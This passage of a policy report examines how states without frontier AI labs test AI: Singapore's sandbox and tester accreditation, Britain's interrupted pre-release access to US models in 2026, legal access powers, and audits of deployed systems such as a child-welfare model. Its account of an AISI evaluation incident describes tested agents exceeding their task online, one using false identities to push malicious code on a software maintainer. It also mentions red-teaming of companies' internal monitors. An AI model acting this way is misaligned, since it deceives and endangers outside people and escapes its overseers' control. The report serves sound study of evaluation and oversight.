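The government also works with companies in Singapore that build products on other developers' models. In February 2025 IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired specialist testing firms with companies already using generative AI. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, the government wanted to learn which testing practices work and to create a market for outside testers.

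The pilot became a standing programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 it had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, including agents, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. Those figures don't show how many companies found a serious fault, or whether any of them held back a product because of one.

In the same month the government announced a scheme, run by the AI Verify Foundation, to accredit testing firms. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (EDB, 2026) describes the scheme's customers as companies that want outsiders to find weaknesses in an AI product before they deploy it. Applicants have to pass checks on their technical competence, track record and finances. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the first five firms, including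 PwC Singapore and the testing company Resaro, received accreditation in October.

Accrediting private testers is a sensible way for a small institute to get more AI systems tested. A few dozen public employees could never test every chatbot in every bank and clinic, but they can write a method and check that private firms apply it competently. The main weakness is that the company being tested pays the tester. Accreditation can exclude incompetent testers, but it is less effective against those who go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

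### What access Singapore has

Much of Singapore's published testing has used open-weight models. Three of the four models in the 2024 challenge were open-weight, as were both models in the multilingual exercise of February 2025. To test closed models, Singapore depends on the developer's cooperation or on the service that any customer can buy.

Since 2023, Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions to red-team its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). On 14 October 2026, the company and Singapore's digital ministry signed a memorandum of understanding that covers safety testing. That week Anthropic also helped the institute train officials and civil society experts in evaluation. But Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the region, said at the launch that the memorandum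 gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release. Singaporean organisations may apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity users, as organisations anywhere can (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

IMDA had reason to want early access. In June 2026 it had signed an agreement with Microsoft after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. IMDA said then that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Under the agreement, the two sides develop tests together, including multilingual ones. They also agreed to explore a framework for access and write a white paper on it, according to TechNode Global. Microsoft offers an indirect route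 to the leading models because it sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud, but it doesn't control when those companies release them.

The other large agreements of 2026 are mainly about using AI, but Google's includes some testing. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million, six times the Digital Trust Centre's grant, to its partnership. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* lists the partnership's aims as applied innovation, talent and wider public access. Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment* mentions new multilingual safety benchmarks and a sandbox in which Singaporean agencies and Google study agents that operate a computer.

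No public record shows that Singapore has tested a closed frontier model before release or had white-box access to one. Public accounts of these agreements also leave out how many queries Singapore's testers may run, who pays for them, and whether a company may review findings before Singapore publishes them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, describes evaluators' publication rights as unsettled and cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought some control over reviewers.

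Even a cooperative company can't guarantee access to its models. The morning after IMDA signed with Microsoft, CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the US government had barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two strongest models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Singapore has also invested in one of the companies it tests. Koh reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, and that more than 1,500 officers in the government's technology agency use the company's coding tool. There is no evidence that these ties have softened any test, and GIC has no role in the institute. Still, any finding that would badly damage Anthropic would come from a government that is also its customer and a large investor. Published rules on who decides whether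 to release such a finding would help.

### Is this oversight?

Arguably, none of this amounts to overseeing the companies that build frontier models. Singapore tests Llama after Meta has released it, and a bad score doesn't oblige Meta to do anything. Leading a joint exercise gives Singapore authority only over that exercise. Constantin makes a related comparison with the European Union, which requires by law the cooperation that Singapore gets by agreement.

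The objection is right about developers. There is no public record of a lab delaying or withdrawing a model because of a Singaporean test, or of Singapore asking one to. But Europe's advantage over Singapore is smaller than it looks, since Constantin also notes that the EU's AI Office has struggled to get the access it is entitled to request, including to Mythos. A country that cooperates with a company may learn more about the company's models than one with a disputed legal right to access. However, it learns only what the company is willing to show, and it has no remedy if the company changes its mind.

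Singapore uses its test results mostly to advise the people who deploy AI. IMDA published a starter kit for testing chatbots and similar applications in January 2026 and another for agents in October. The second kit asks companies to check which tools an agent used, what information it saw and whether it stayed within its permissions. These checks are in line with what the test with South Korea would suggest. IMDA consulted the institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on the second kit. The consultation probably made the kit more practical, but it also gave companies that sell agents a say in what buyers will ask about those agents.

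All of this is voluntary, and the government seems to think that may not be enough. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised the idea of regulating AI safety in September 2026. Two weeks later, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026), she said that existing safeguards, including testing before release, were insufficient because a malicious user can turn to an openly available model instead. That argument applies to Singapore's own position too, because the models it can test most easily are the openly available ones, which nobody can recall.

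### What a poorer state could copy

Singapore's software, Moonshot, is the easiest thing to copy because it is free. A state that adopts it saves months of programming and gets results it can compare with Singapore's. It also takes on Singapore's choices about prompts and scoring, unless it has programmers who can change them.

A government could also copy Singapore's decision to build on a university. Singapore did not have to recruit a new research team or wait for a new agency to start work. This works only where a suitable department exists to designate, but many middle-income countries have at least one group that works on language technology or computer security. A poorer state could start with such a group and a much smaller grant. The 2024 challenge needed organisers, experts who knew their own societies, and four finished models to query, but not a data centre.

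Steady funding is harder for other countries to copy, and it was probably more important than the size of the grant. Two years after its launch, A.I. Verify could not test the models that mattered by then. If a donor had funded the toolkit as a one-off project, the recipient would have been left with a well-made tool for outdated systems. Singapore still had an agency, a foundation and a research centre with the money to build the next one. A country that relies on short grants can expect its first tests to go out of date at about the time the funding ends.

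Singapore specialised in testing Asian languages and everyday applications. American and British testers had concentrated on English and on extreme risks, so an institute that filled this gap could become useful to everyone at fairly low cost. Singapore has four official languages, and for most of the others it relied on experts from partner countries. Its contribution was to bring them together, write the method and run the models. Many poorer states have the speakers and the local knowledge but rely on others for the method. A speciality is worth most to them if they also write the scoring guide and keep control of the test. Kenya could plausibly do this with mobile-money fraud.

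A narrow speciality leaves an institute unable to assess other risks. One that is excellent at finding bias in Malay can't tell its government whether a new model could break into the power grid, and will have to rely on Britain or the United States for that. Specialising is still the better choice for a state with twenty evaluators, because they would do nothing well if they were spread over every risk.

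Singapore's commercial appeal is the part of its route that a poor country can't reproduce. It ranks second of 121 countries for use of Claude relative to population, by Anthropic's own index, and it offers rich customers, a regional headquarters and a very large investor. These give a company good reason to open an office and spend a day training local evaluators. Singapore's testing record surely helped too, and Anthropic's executives praised it at the launch. But a country with the same testing skill and few paying customers would probably wait longer for an answer if it asked for the same treatment.

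## Britain's interrupted access to new models in 2026, and what law can secure

Britain is an awkward example of a country without a frontier lab, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its owner, Google, is an American company, like Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's public evaluator, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is about the best that a government in its position could hope to build. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the labs, and tells job applicants that they will have "priority access to top models". Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

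Britain is skilled at testing AI models, but that skill is not enough to secure access to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's access depends on the labs' goodwill. In September 2026, that goodwill turned out to depend partly on the US government.

### September and October 2026

During the summer, the US government took more control over who could use new models. In June, the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, in an order it later lifted. That month it also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In early August, officials met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review of closed models, though the White House might never publish the details, according to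 TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the labs also needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners may use. It had announced that access was limited to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen it. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to AISI before release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time the company had left the institute out. In the same week AISI tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic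 did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). At that point the problem seemed limited to one company and one unusual product.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American testers had examined them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). They said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies".

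What the companies did is less clear. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that the company had not submitted. Whether OpenAI held back Sol and Luna is uncertain. The official also told Politico that American review had come first for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished with it. It is also unclear when the White House made the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) gives the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, but it would mean that the White House made the request at least three weeks before Politico reported it.

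On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. Butcher, who also draws on the Telegraph, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. If that is right, the American decision had affected even DeepMind, which is based in London, though Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

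Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Anthropic's models, it lasted at least 40 days, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal.

### What early access had produced

AISI began testing unreleased models in early 2024. It says it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart before their release. In 2025 it tested whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 would act against its users' intentions. In April 2026 it measured the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found some of the largest jumps it had seen. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which presumably cost a company less to fix before the public has the model.

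Early access gives AISI more time, and AISI also gets a different product from the one on sale. As a trusted partner, it can have a developer's filters against hacking switched off. It has also attacked monitoring systems that the companies use internally and customers don't see.

Losing this access restricts AISI's testing more for some models than for others. Opus 5.5 went on general release, so AISI could have tested it as a paying customer, with the filters on. AISI could not have done the same with Mythos 5.1, because only partners that Anthropic approved could use it.

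AISI still had plenty to do. On 28 September, during the dispute, it published a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Much of its other work, such as its testing software and studies of persuasion, never needed unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to build on this by helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers, which the national accreditation service could certify. That resembles Singapore's scheme and would make the institute harder to sideline. It would not replace the lost access, though, because an accredited British firm has no more right to an unreleased American model than AISI has.

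### How far open-weight models can stand in

An evaluator that loses access to closed models can still download open-weight ones. How much it can learn from them depends on how far they lag behind closed models, and AISI has measured this gap for hacking.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers look for the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and count the months between their release dates.

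GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. It got about as far in the network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network attack. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests and because a model may stall through poor long-range planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

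The figure should not be read as a fixed delay, because GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February, before the large jump in closed models in April. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. Tests of the next strong open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave a partial answer in July. Open models were still improving quickly, but the best closed ones were well ahead. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading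 models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Testing open models is therefore a good substitute for some purposes. It gives a government direct evidence of what criminals can do with those models after removing the safeguards. It is also cheap. At the developers' list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small institute could afford hundreds of runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

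Testing only open models gives a government no advance warning, because anyone can already use the abilities it finds. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, since a government that knows what the best closed model can do has some months to improve its defences before similar abilities spread without safeguards. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, the 40 days without Mythos 5.1 took up between a fifth and a third of Britain's preparation time, unless American officials privately shared what they had found.

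All these figures concern hacking. AISI warns against applying them to other abilities, so a ministry worried about biological weapons can't assume it has the same few months.

### What a secure test environment requires

Switching off a model's filters to see its full ability also makes the test more dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents went beyond their task in ten of the evaluation's 122 runs, which covered seven models. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented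 it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so they reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox. They then used that access in ways nobody had planned for. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The instructions didn't prohibit deceiving real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The evaluation had no live monitoring of its own, so staff learned of the problem from general security monitoring, which flagged unusual outbound traffic.

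AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after making three changes. It tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation, and added monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. It also changed its test design to limit in advance the damage from an agent that exceeds its instructions, and to have staff check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

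A small institute could adopt these safeguards, but it might not be able to respond to an incident as AISI did. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, searched all 122 transcripts, worked with the website involved to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. Several of its teams then spent weeks on repairs with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An institute with twenty evaluators would probably have had to stop all its other work, and its government would have had to explain to foreign companies why a public body's software was attacking them.

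Using open-weight models doesn't remove this hazard. AISI found that the safeguards of the open models it tested were little obstacle, and Kimi K3's did not stop the model from attempting attacks. A new evaluator would be wise to begin with tests that need no internet connection, and to record who can shut down a run at any hour before it attempts anything harder. It can also draw on published advice, such as the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*. It could also run dangerous tests on a partner's machines, but that would give the partner infrastructure authority over them.

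The incident is also evidence that open models are poor stand-ins for studying how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none. The numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Even so, testing only the other six models would have given little reason to expect what Mythos 5 did.

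### What European and Korean law provides

Britain did not legislate for access after the dispute, and AISI's access returned on the same terms as before. The day after the reported reversal, Narayan was due to announce changes to a cyber security bill. Butcher describes these as stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, and Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, also reports new arrangements for responding to incidents. On the same day, AISI stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

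The European Union can compel developers to provide access to their models. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model falls into this class by default if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under Article 91, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk on a European scale, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 101, a company that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its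 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion. Under the Act's original timetable, the fines came into force on 2 August 2026.

These powers might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that a company places on the European market, and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. The Act also does not set up routine government testing before release. It lets the AI Office check whether a company is obeying the rules, whereas AISI received unreleased models with their filters off because companies chose to share them. The AI Office has had difficulty getting access to Mythos, so even allowing for the lost weeks, Britain has so far gained earlier and deeper access through goodwill than Europe has through law.

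The law could still matter when a company is under pressure from its own government. In September, a company that defied the White House would have annoyed its own government to honour a voluntary arrangement with another. A company with a European legal duty can at least reply that breaching it would cost billions. That might be enough to resist an informal request, but not a binding order like the one in June, which would leave the company to break one government's law or withdraw its model from the other's market. A country that imports nuclear reactors is exposed to the vendor's government in a similar way, although it has physical possession of the reactor.

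South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, is much milder. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must name a representative in the country. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), which is negligible for a frontier lab, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

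The Korean law leaves the assessment to the company and gives the country's AI safety institute no general right to test. Its most useful provision for other states may be the local representative, a named person who is legally obliged to deal with a regulator's questions about a foreign model. A country doesn't need Europe's market or budget to ask for one.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other countries without a frontier developer have gone even as far as South Korea. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules in four areas across their twenty jurisdictions: evaluation, duties to assess large-scale risks, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision in three or more of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every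 area.

The binding rules are often poorly suited to regulating the models themselves. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, and the careful definitions tend to appear in non-binding strategies and guidance. Prohibitions cover what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. An authority enforcing a rule on use usually has to wait until someone has caused harm, and can't act on a test showing that a model could help with an attack.

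Four in five of the bodies in charge had their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. A bank supervisor or a privacy regulator therefore handles AI through duties it already imposes on banks or on companies that hold personal data. Such a regulator has inspectors, legal powers and firms that are used to answering its letters, an advantage that Schwab and colleagues' emphasis on gaps tends to obscure. However, its powers don't extend to the company that developed the model.

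Schwab and colleagues conclude that states can close many of these gaps alone, without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. That seems right for incident reporting and for rules on firms that use AI. It is less convincing for access to unreleased models, because even if a state requires access by law, the developer or the developer's government may still decline to cooperate.

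### Leicht's objection and the replies

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that states without a frontier developer should try to regulate one. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, such regulation only ever had a marginal effect on frontier development and is now counterproductive. The AI Act was the best attempt, but it has been delayed repeatedly and would be politically hard to enforce against an American lab. International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Europe could once set rules for foreign technology companies partly because few people in Washington were paying attention, but that has changed. Meanwhile, states without a frontier developer bear AI's disruption and capture few of its gains. Leicht thinks they should concentrate on how organisations within their borders use AI.

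The events of 2026 support much of this. Britain is a close ally of the United States, yet a request from one White House office was apparently enough to cut off its access to at least one company's models. Lobbying, rather than any law, seems to have restored that access.

The disagreement is partly about whether a rule in one market changes the model everywhere. European privacy law spread because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with it and had no reason to maintain a laxer version elsewhere. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the extra paperwork. That supports Leicht's case. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. To avoid them in other markets, a company that has signed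 the code would have to build separate models, so meeting the European standard everywhere is cheaper. Christoph accepts that something similar could happen with frontier models if Europe specifies its requirements early enough.

Both may be right about different duties. Writing a risk report for Brussels won't protect anyone in Nairobi, but a rule that makes a developer train its model to refuse certain requests probably will. Evaluation in Europe protects people elsewhere only in some cases. Every user benefits if European testers find a flaw and the developer repairs the model, but if the testers only receive a confidential report, other governments learn nothing unless Europe shares it.

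Schwab and colleagues reply more cautiously that nobody could properly test the claim that these states' rules are marginal, because existing surveys counted bills and strategies without recording who had to do what, or with what legal force. Their own mapping improves on those surveys, but its findings mostly favour Leicht. Although states have written a great deal of policy, they have imposed almost no requirements on developers. This fits his view that they can't constrain the labs, and it fits equally well with the view that they have barely tried.

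His claim that regulation is counterproductive is less well supported. If strict rules drove developers away, Britain should have kept its access, because it had no binding testing law and the companies liked working with its institute. It lost access anyway, so refraining from regulation evidently doesn't make access much more secure either.

What most states can secure by law depends mainly on how much a developer would lose by leaving. The European Union can threaten a large fine because few companies would give up its market. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample, but a lab that dislikes those duties could stop selling there. Leicht's advice suits such countries better than it suits Europe. A central bank can forbid local banks to use a model that nobody has tested in the local languages. It doesn't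 need permission from the US government or American developers to do this, but it does need someone who can carry out the test.

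## Testing AI systems already in use in the Global South

A country with a dozen capable evaluators has to choose what they will test. Most AI safety institutes began by testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America would rather start with systems already used to help decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses it on people. For example, a credit-scoring system can shut out everyone who works for cash. A translation tool can fail in a language nobody tested, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has reported translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. A model can pass every frontier test and still cause such harm, because the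 outcome depends partly on the courts, regulators and records around it, which differ between countries.

Orembo accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention, and people who would test frontier models first can accept that a welfare algorithm can ruin lives. They disagree about where to begin. The argument for starting with frontier models is that new abilities spread to every country within months and could do enormous damage, while a faulty credit score affects fewer people and can be corrected later. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) call the risks of frontier models universal but expect the effects to be unequal.

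### One audit, from question to consequence

The most detailed evidence for testing deployed systems comes from Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who write for Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. They draw on six of its engagements. Three were audits in the strict sense, of a hospital alarm system in Brazil, a job-matching service and a national child-welfare model. The other three were a set of thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia, pandemic work for a development bank, and a regional study for the United Nations.

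In the child-welfare audit, Eticas examined whether the model finds the children who most need help. A Latin American government, which the paper doesn't name, was using it to score 3.9 million children on 280 variables from seven sets of official records. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot areas received a list, with alerts for the 5% of children who scored highest. Eticas got broad access to the data because the international body that had paid for the system asked for the audit.

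Eticas first checked what the model predicted. Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but no register records that directly. The model instead predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because this was the easiest of five possible stand-ins to predict. A child whose abuse the agency never learned of therefore counted as safe in the data, and the model learned to give higher scores to children like those the agency already knew.

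The headline accuracy figure was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which measures ranking. Given one child who later entered the programme and one who did not, the model ranks the first higher 94% of the time. This figure doesn't measure performance at the cut-off for alerts, where the model caught 73% of the children who entered the programme. Only about 3 children in 1,000 entered it, so a group of 100,000 would include 300 of them. The model would issue 5,000 alerts for that group, catching 219 of the 300 and missing 81. Nearly 4,800 alerts would concern children who never enter the programme, though some of them may need help too. This is much better than picking 5,000 names at random, which would catch about 15, but a caseworker who takes 0.94 to mean that 94% of the alerts are right will be badly wrong. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94.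 Rarity doesn't affect that measure, but it is why so many of the alerts are false alarms.

Eticas then compared groups of children. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrants have no national identity number and so barely appear in the records. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the developers had removed indigenous status from the data, a step that mainly made the difference harder to monitor. Scores also rose as parents' schooling and local incomes fell, and Eticas concluded that the model was in effect detecting poverty. But Eticas was not neutral, since it had publicly predicted this when the government announced the system, and poverty may really make separation more likely. The clearest fault is that the live system scored 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without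 information on their parents, every month, although the developers had left both groups out of training and testing.

Eticas advised the ministry to tell caseworkers what the score predicts and how many children it misses, and to record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. It delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody published it. Eticas doesn't know whether the ministry changed anything, and assumes the model is still running. Because the paper can't name the country, outsiders can't check its account.

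A much cruder check than Eticas's had far more effect in Buenos Aires, where a court could obtain the records of the city's face recognition system and act on them. Two civil society groups had challenged the system, which the city could legally use only to look for people on a list of fugitives. The court ordered a technical examination, which found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

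### Why there are so few audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't describe how they searched, and their total depends on what counts as one item. A university lab in Chile has published summaries for more than a dozen public systems, and counting each separately would take the total past twenty. Any plausible count would still fall short of 234. Some evaluators have also tried to audit systems and failed. Amnesty International, for example, could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it never got access.

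Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute this to funding. Every evaluation in the paper took place because a development bank or aid agency chose to pay for it, not because a law or a grant required it. Roughly a dozen institutions provide most of the $350–600 million a year that goes into AI for development, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to require both evaluation and publication in every grant. They cite medicine as one precedent, where clinical trial registrations tripled within two years after journal editors decided in 2005 to refuse unregistered trials.

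Conditions of this kind would probably produce more audits. They would also produce more work for Eticas, and a record of paid jobs can't show how often a ministry wanted an audit but found nobody to do it. A requirement isn't always enough, either. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their hiring software, but fewer than 5% of those covered have published one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves describe state capacity as "the binding constraint", since a landslide warning on a dashboard is useless if nobody can get it to the village. A lack of funding may well explain why audits don't happen, but it is a weaker explanation for why the audits that do happen have so little effect.

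### Missing skills and awkward laws

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, puts more weight on missing capacity. Its report *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, by Dias, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and South-East Asia. Assurance means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Dias thanks Galdon Clavell for contributing, so the two accounts aren't fully independent where they agree.

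Evaluators need to know machine learning and statistics, and often law or social science if they test deployed systems. Courses are scarce and expensive, and people who learn these skills tend to leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Even adapting an existing test can take months. A widely used English benchmark for social bias has no questions on caste, so a team in India had to rewrite the questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages and devise new scoring before it could run the test. Budgets are also small. India initially set aside about $2 million for AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, while Britain's institute alone had a budget of $65 million in 2025.

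Legal obstacles mainly affect tests of deployed systems, because these tests often need personal records. Dias describes a Kenyan research organisation, AICE Africa, that had to keep data on the devices that held it and add blockchain encryption to comply with data protection rules. She thinks anonymising the data could have protected privacy equally well at a much lower cost. American privacy law can also prevent companies from giving foreign authorities the communications those authorities need to assess some systems.

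Political pressure makes governments even more cautious. The EU's AI rules drew threats of tariffs, and a government that depends on foreign aid would find such threats much harder to resist. Most developing countries have no AI-specific law that requires testing. One interviewee said that the companies that test their systems are mainly those with international clients, and that they do so because of rules in richer countries.

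Dias recommends that a government first assess the country's AI risks with both affected communities and technical experts, then choose tests that address those risks. It should test whole applications as well as the underlying models, because many local products add instructions, filters and local data to a model that someone else built. Where resources are scarce, she would start with health care, education, energy, finance and national security, though that is still a lot for a small team to cover. She expects many public agencies to lack the staff for this, so she wants governments to support and supervise private firms, universities and civil society groups that can do the testing.

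For states that struggle with technical tests, she suggests checking organisations instead, by asking whether a company has procedures for managing risk and follows them. This is cheaper, and an international standard for it already exists. But in the case of the child-welfare model, a review of the paperwork might have exposed the problem with its choice of target but would not have revealed the differences between groups, which Eticas found by analysing the scores.

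### A proposed institute and a new network

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute that would cover both kinds of testing. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Obtaining that computing power would be hard because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. In the survey they cite, only 11 of 41 African states showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, though the data end in November 2023. They do not specify a host or budget for the institute. In July 2026, Orembo was still calling for such an institute under the African Union because she doubts that 54 countries could each build their own.

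The nearest thing to it so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, which opened on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British Foreign Office fund it. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes it as the twelfth lab in their joint programme and the first on policy and governance. According to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*, the hub will provide open research, training, and tools for detecting risks in several African languages. Neither announcement gives the size of the grant.

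The hub's announced work is mostly research and teaching. The *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) of the Global Center on AI Governance, which co-leads the hub, describes a project in which community groups help build a register of the harms AI does to women and girls. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a planned honours course in technical AI safety, which could eventually supply some of the missing evaluators.

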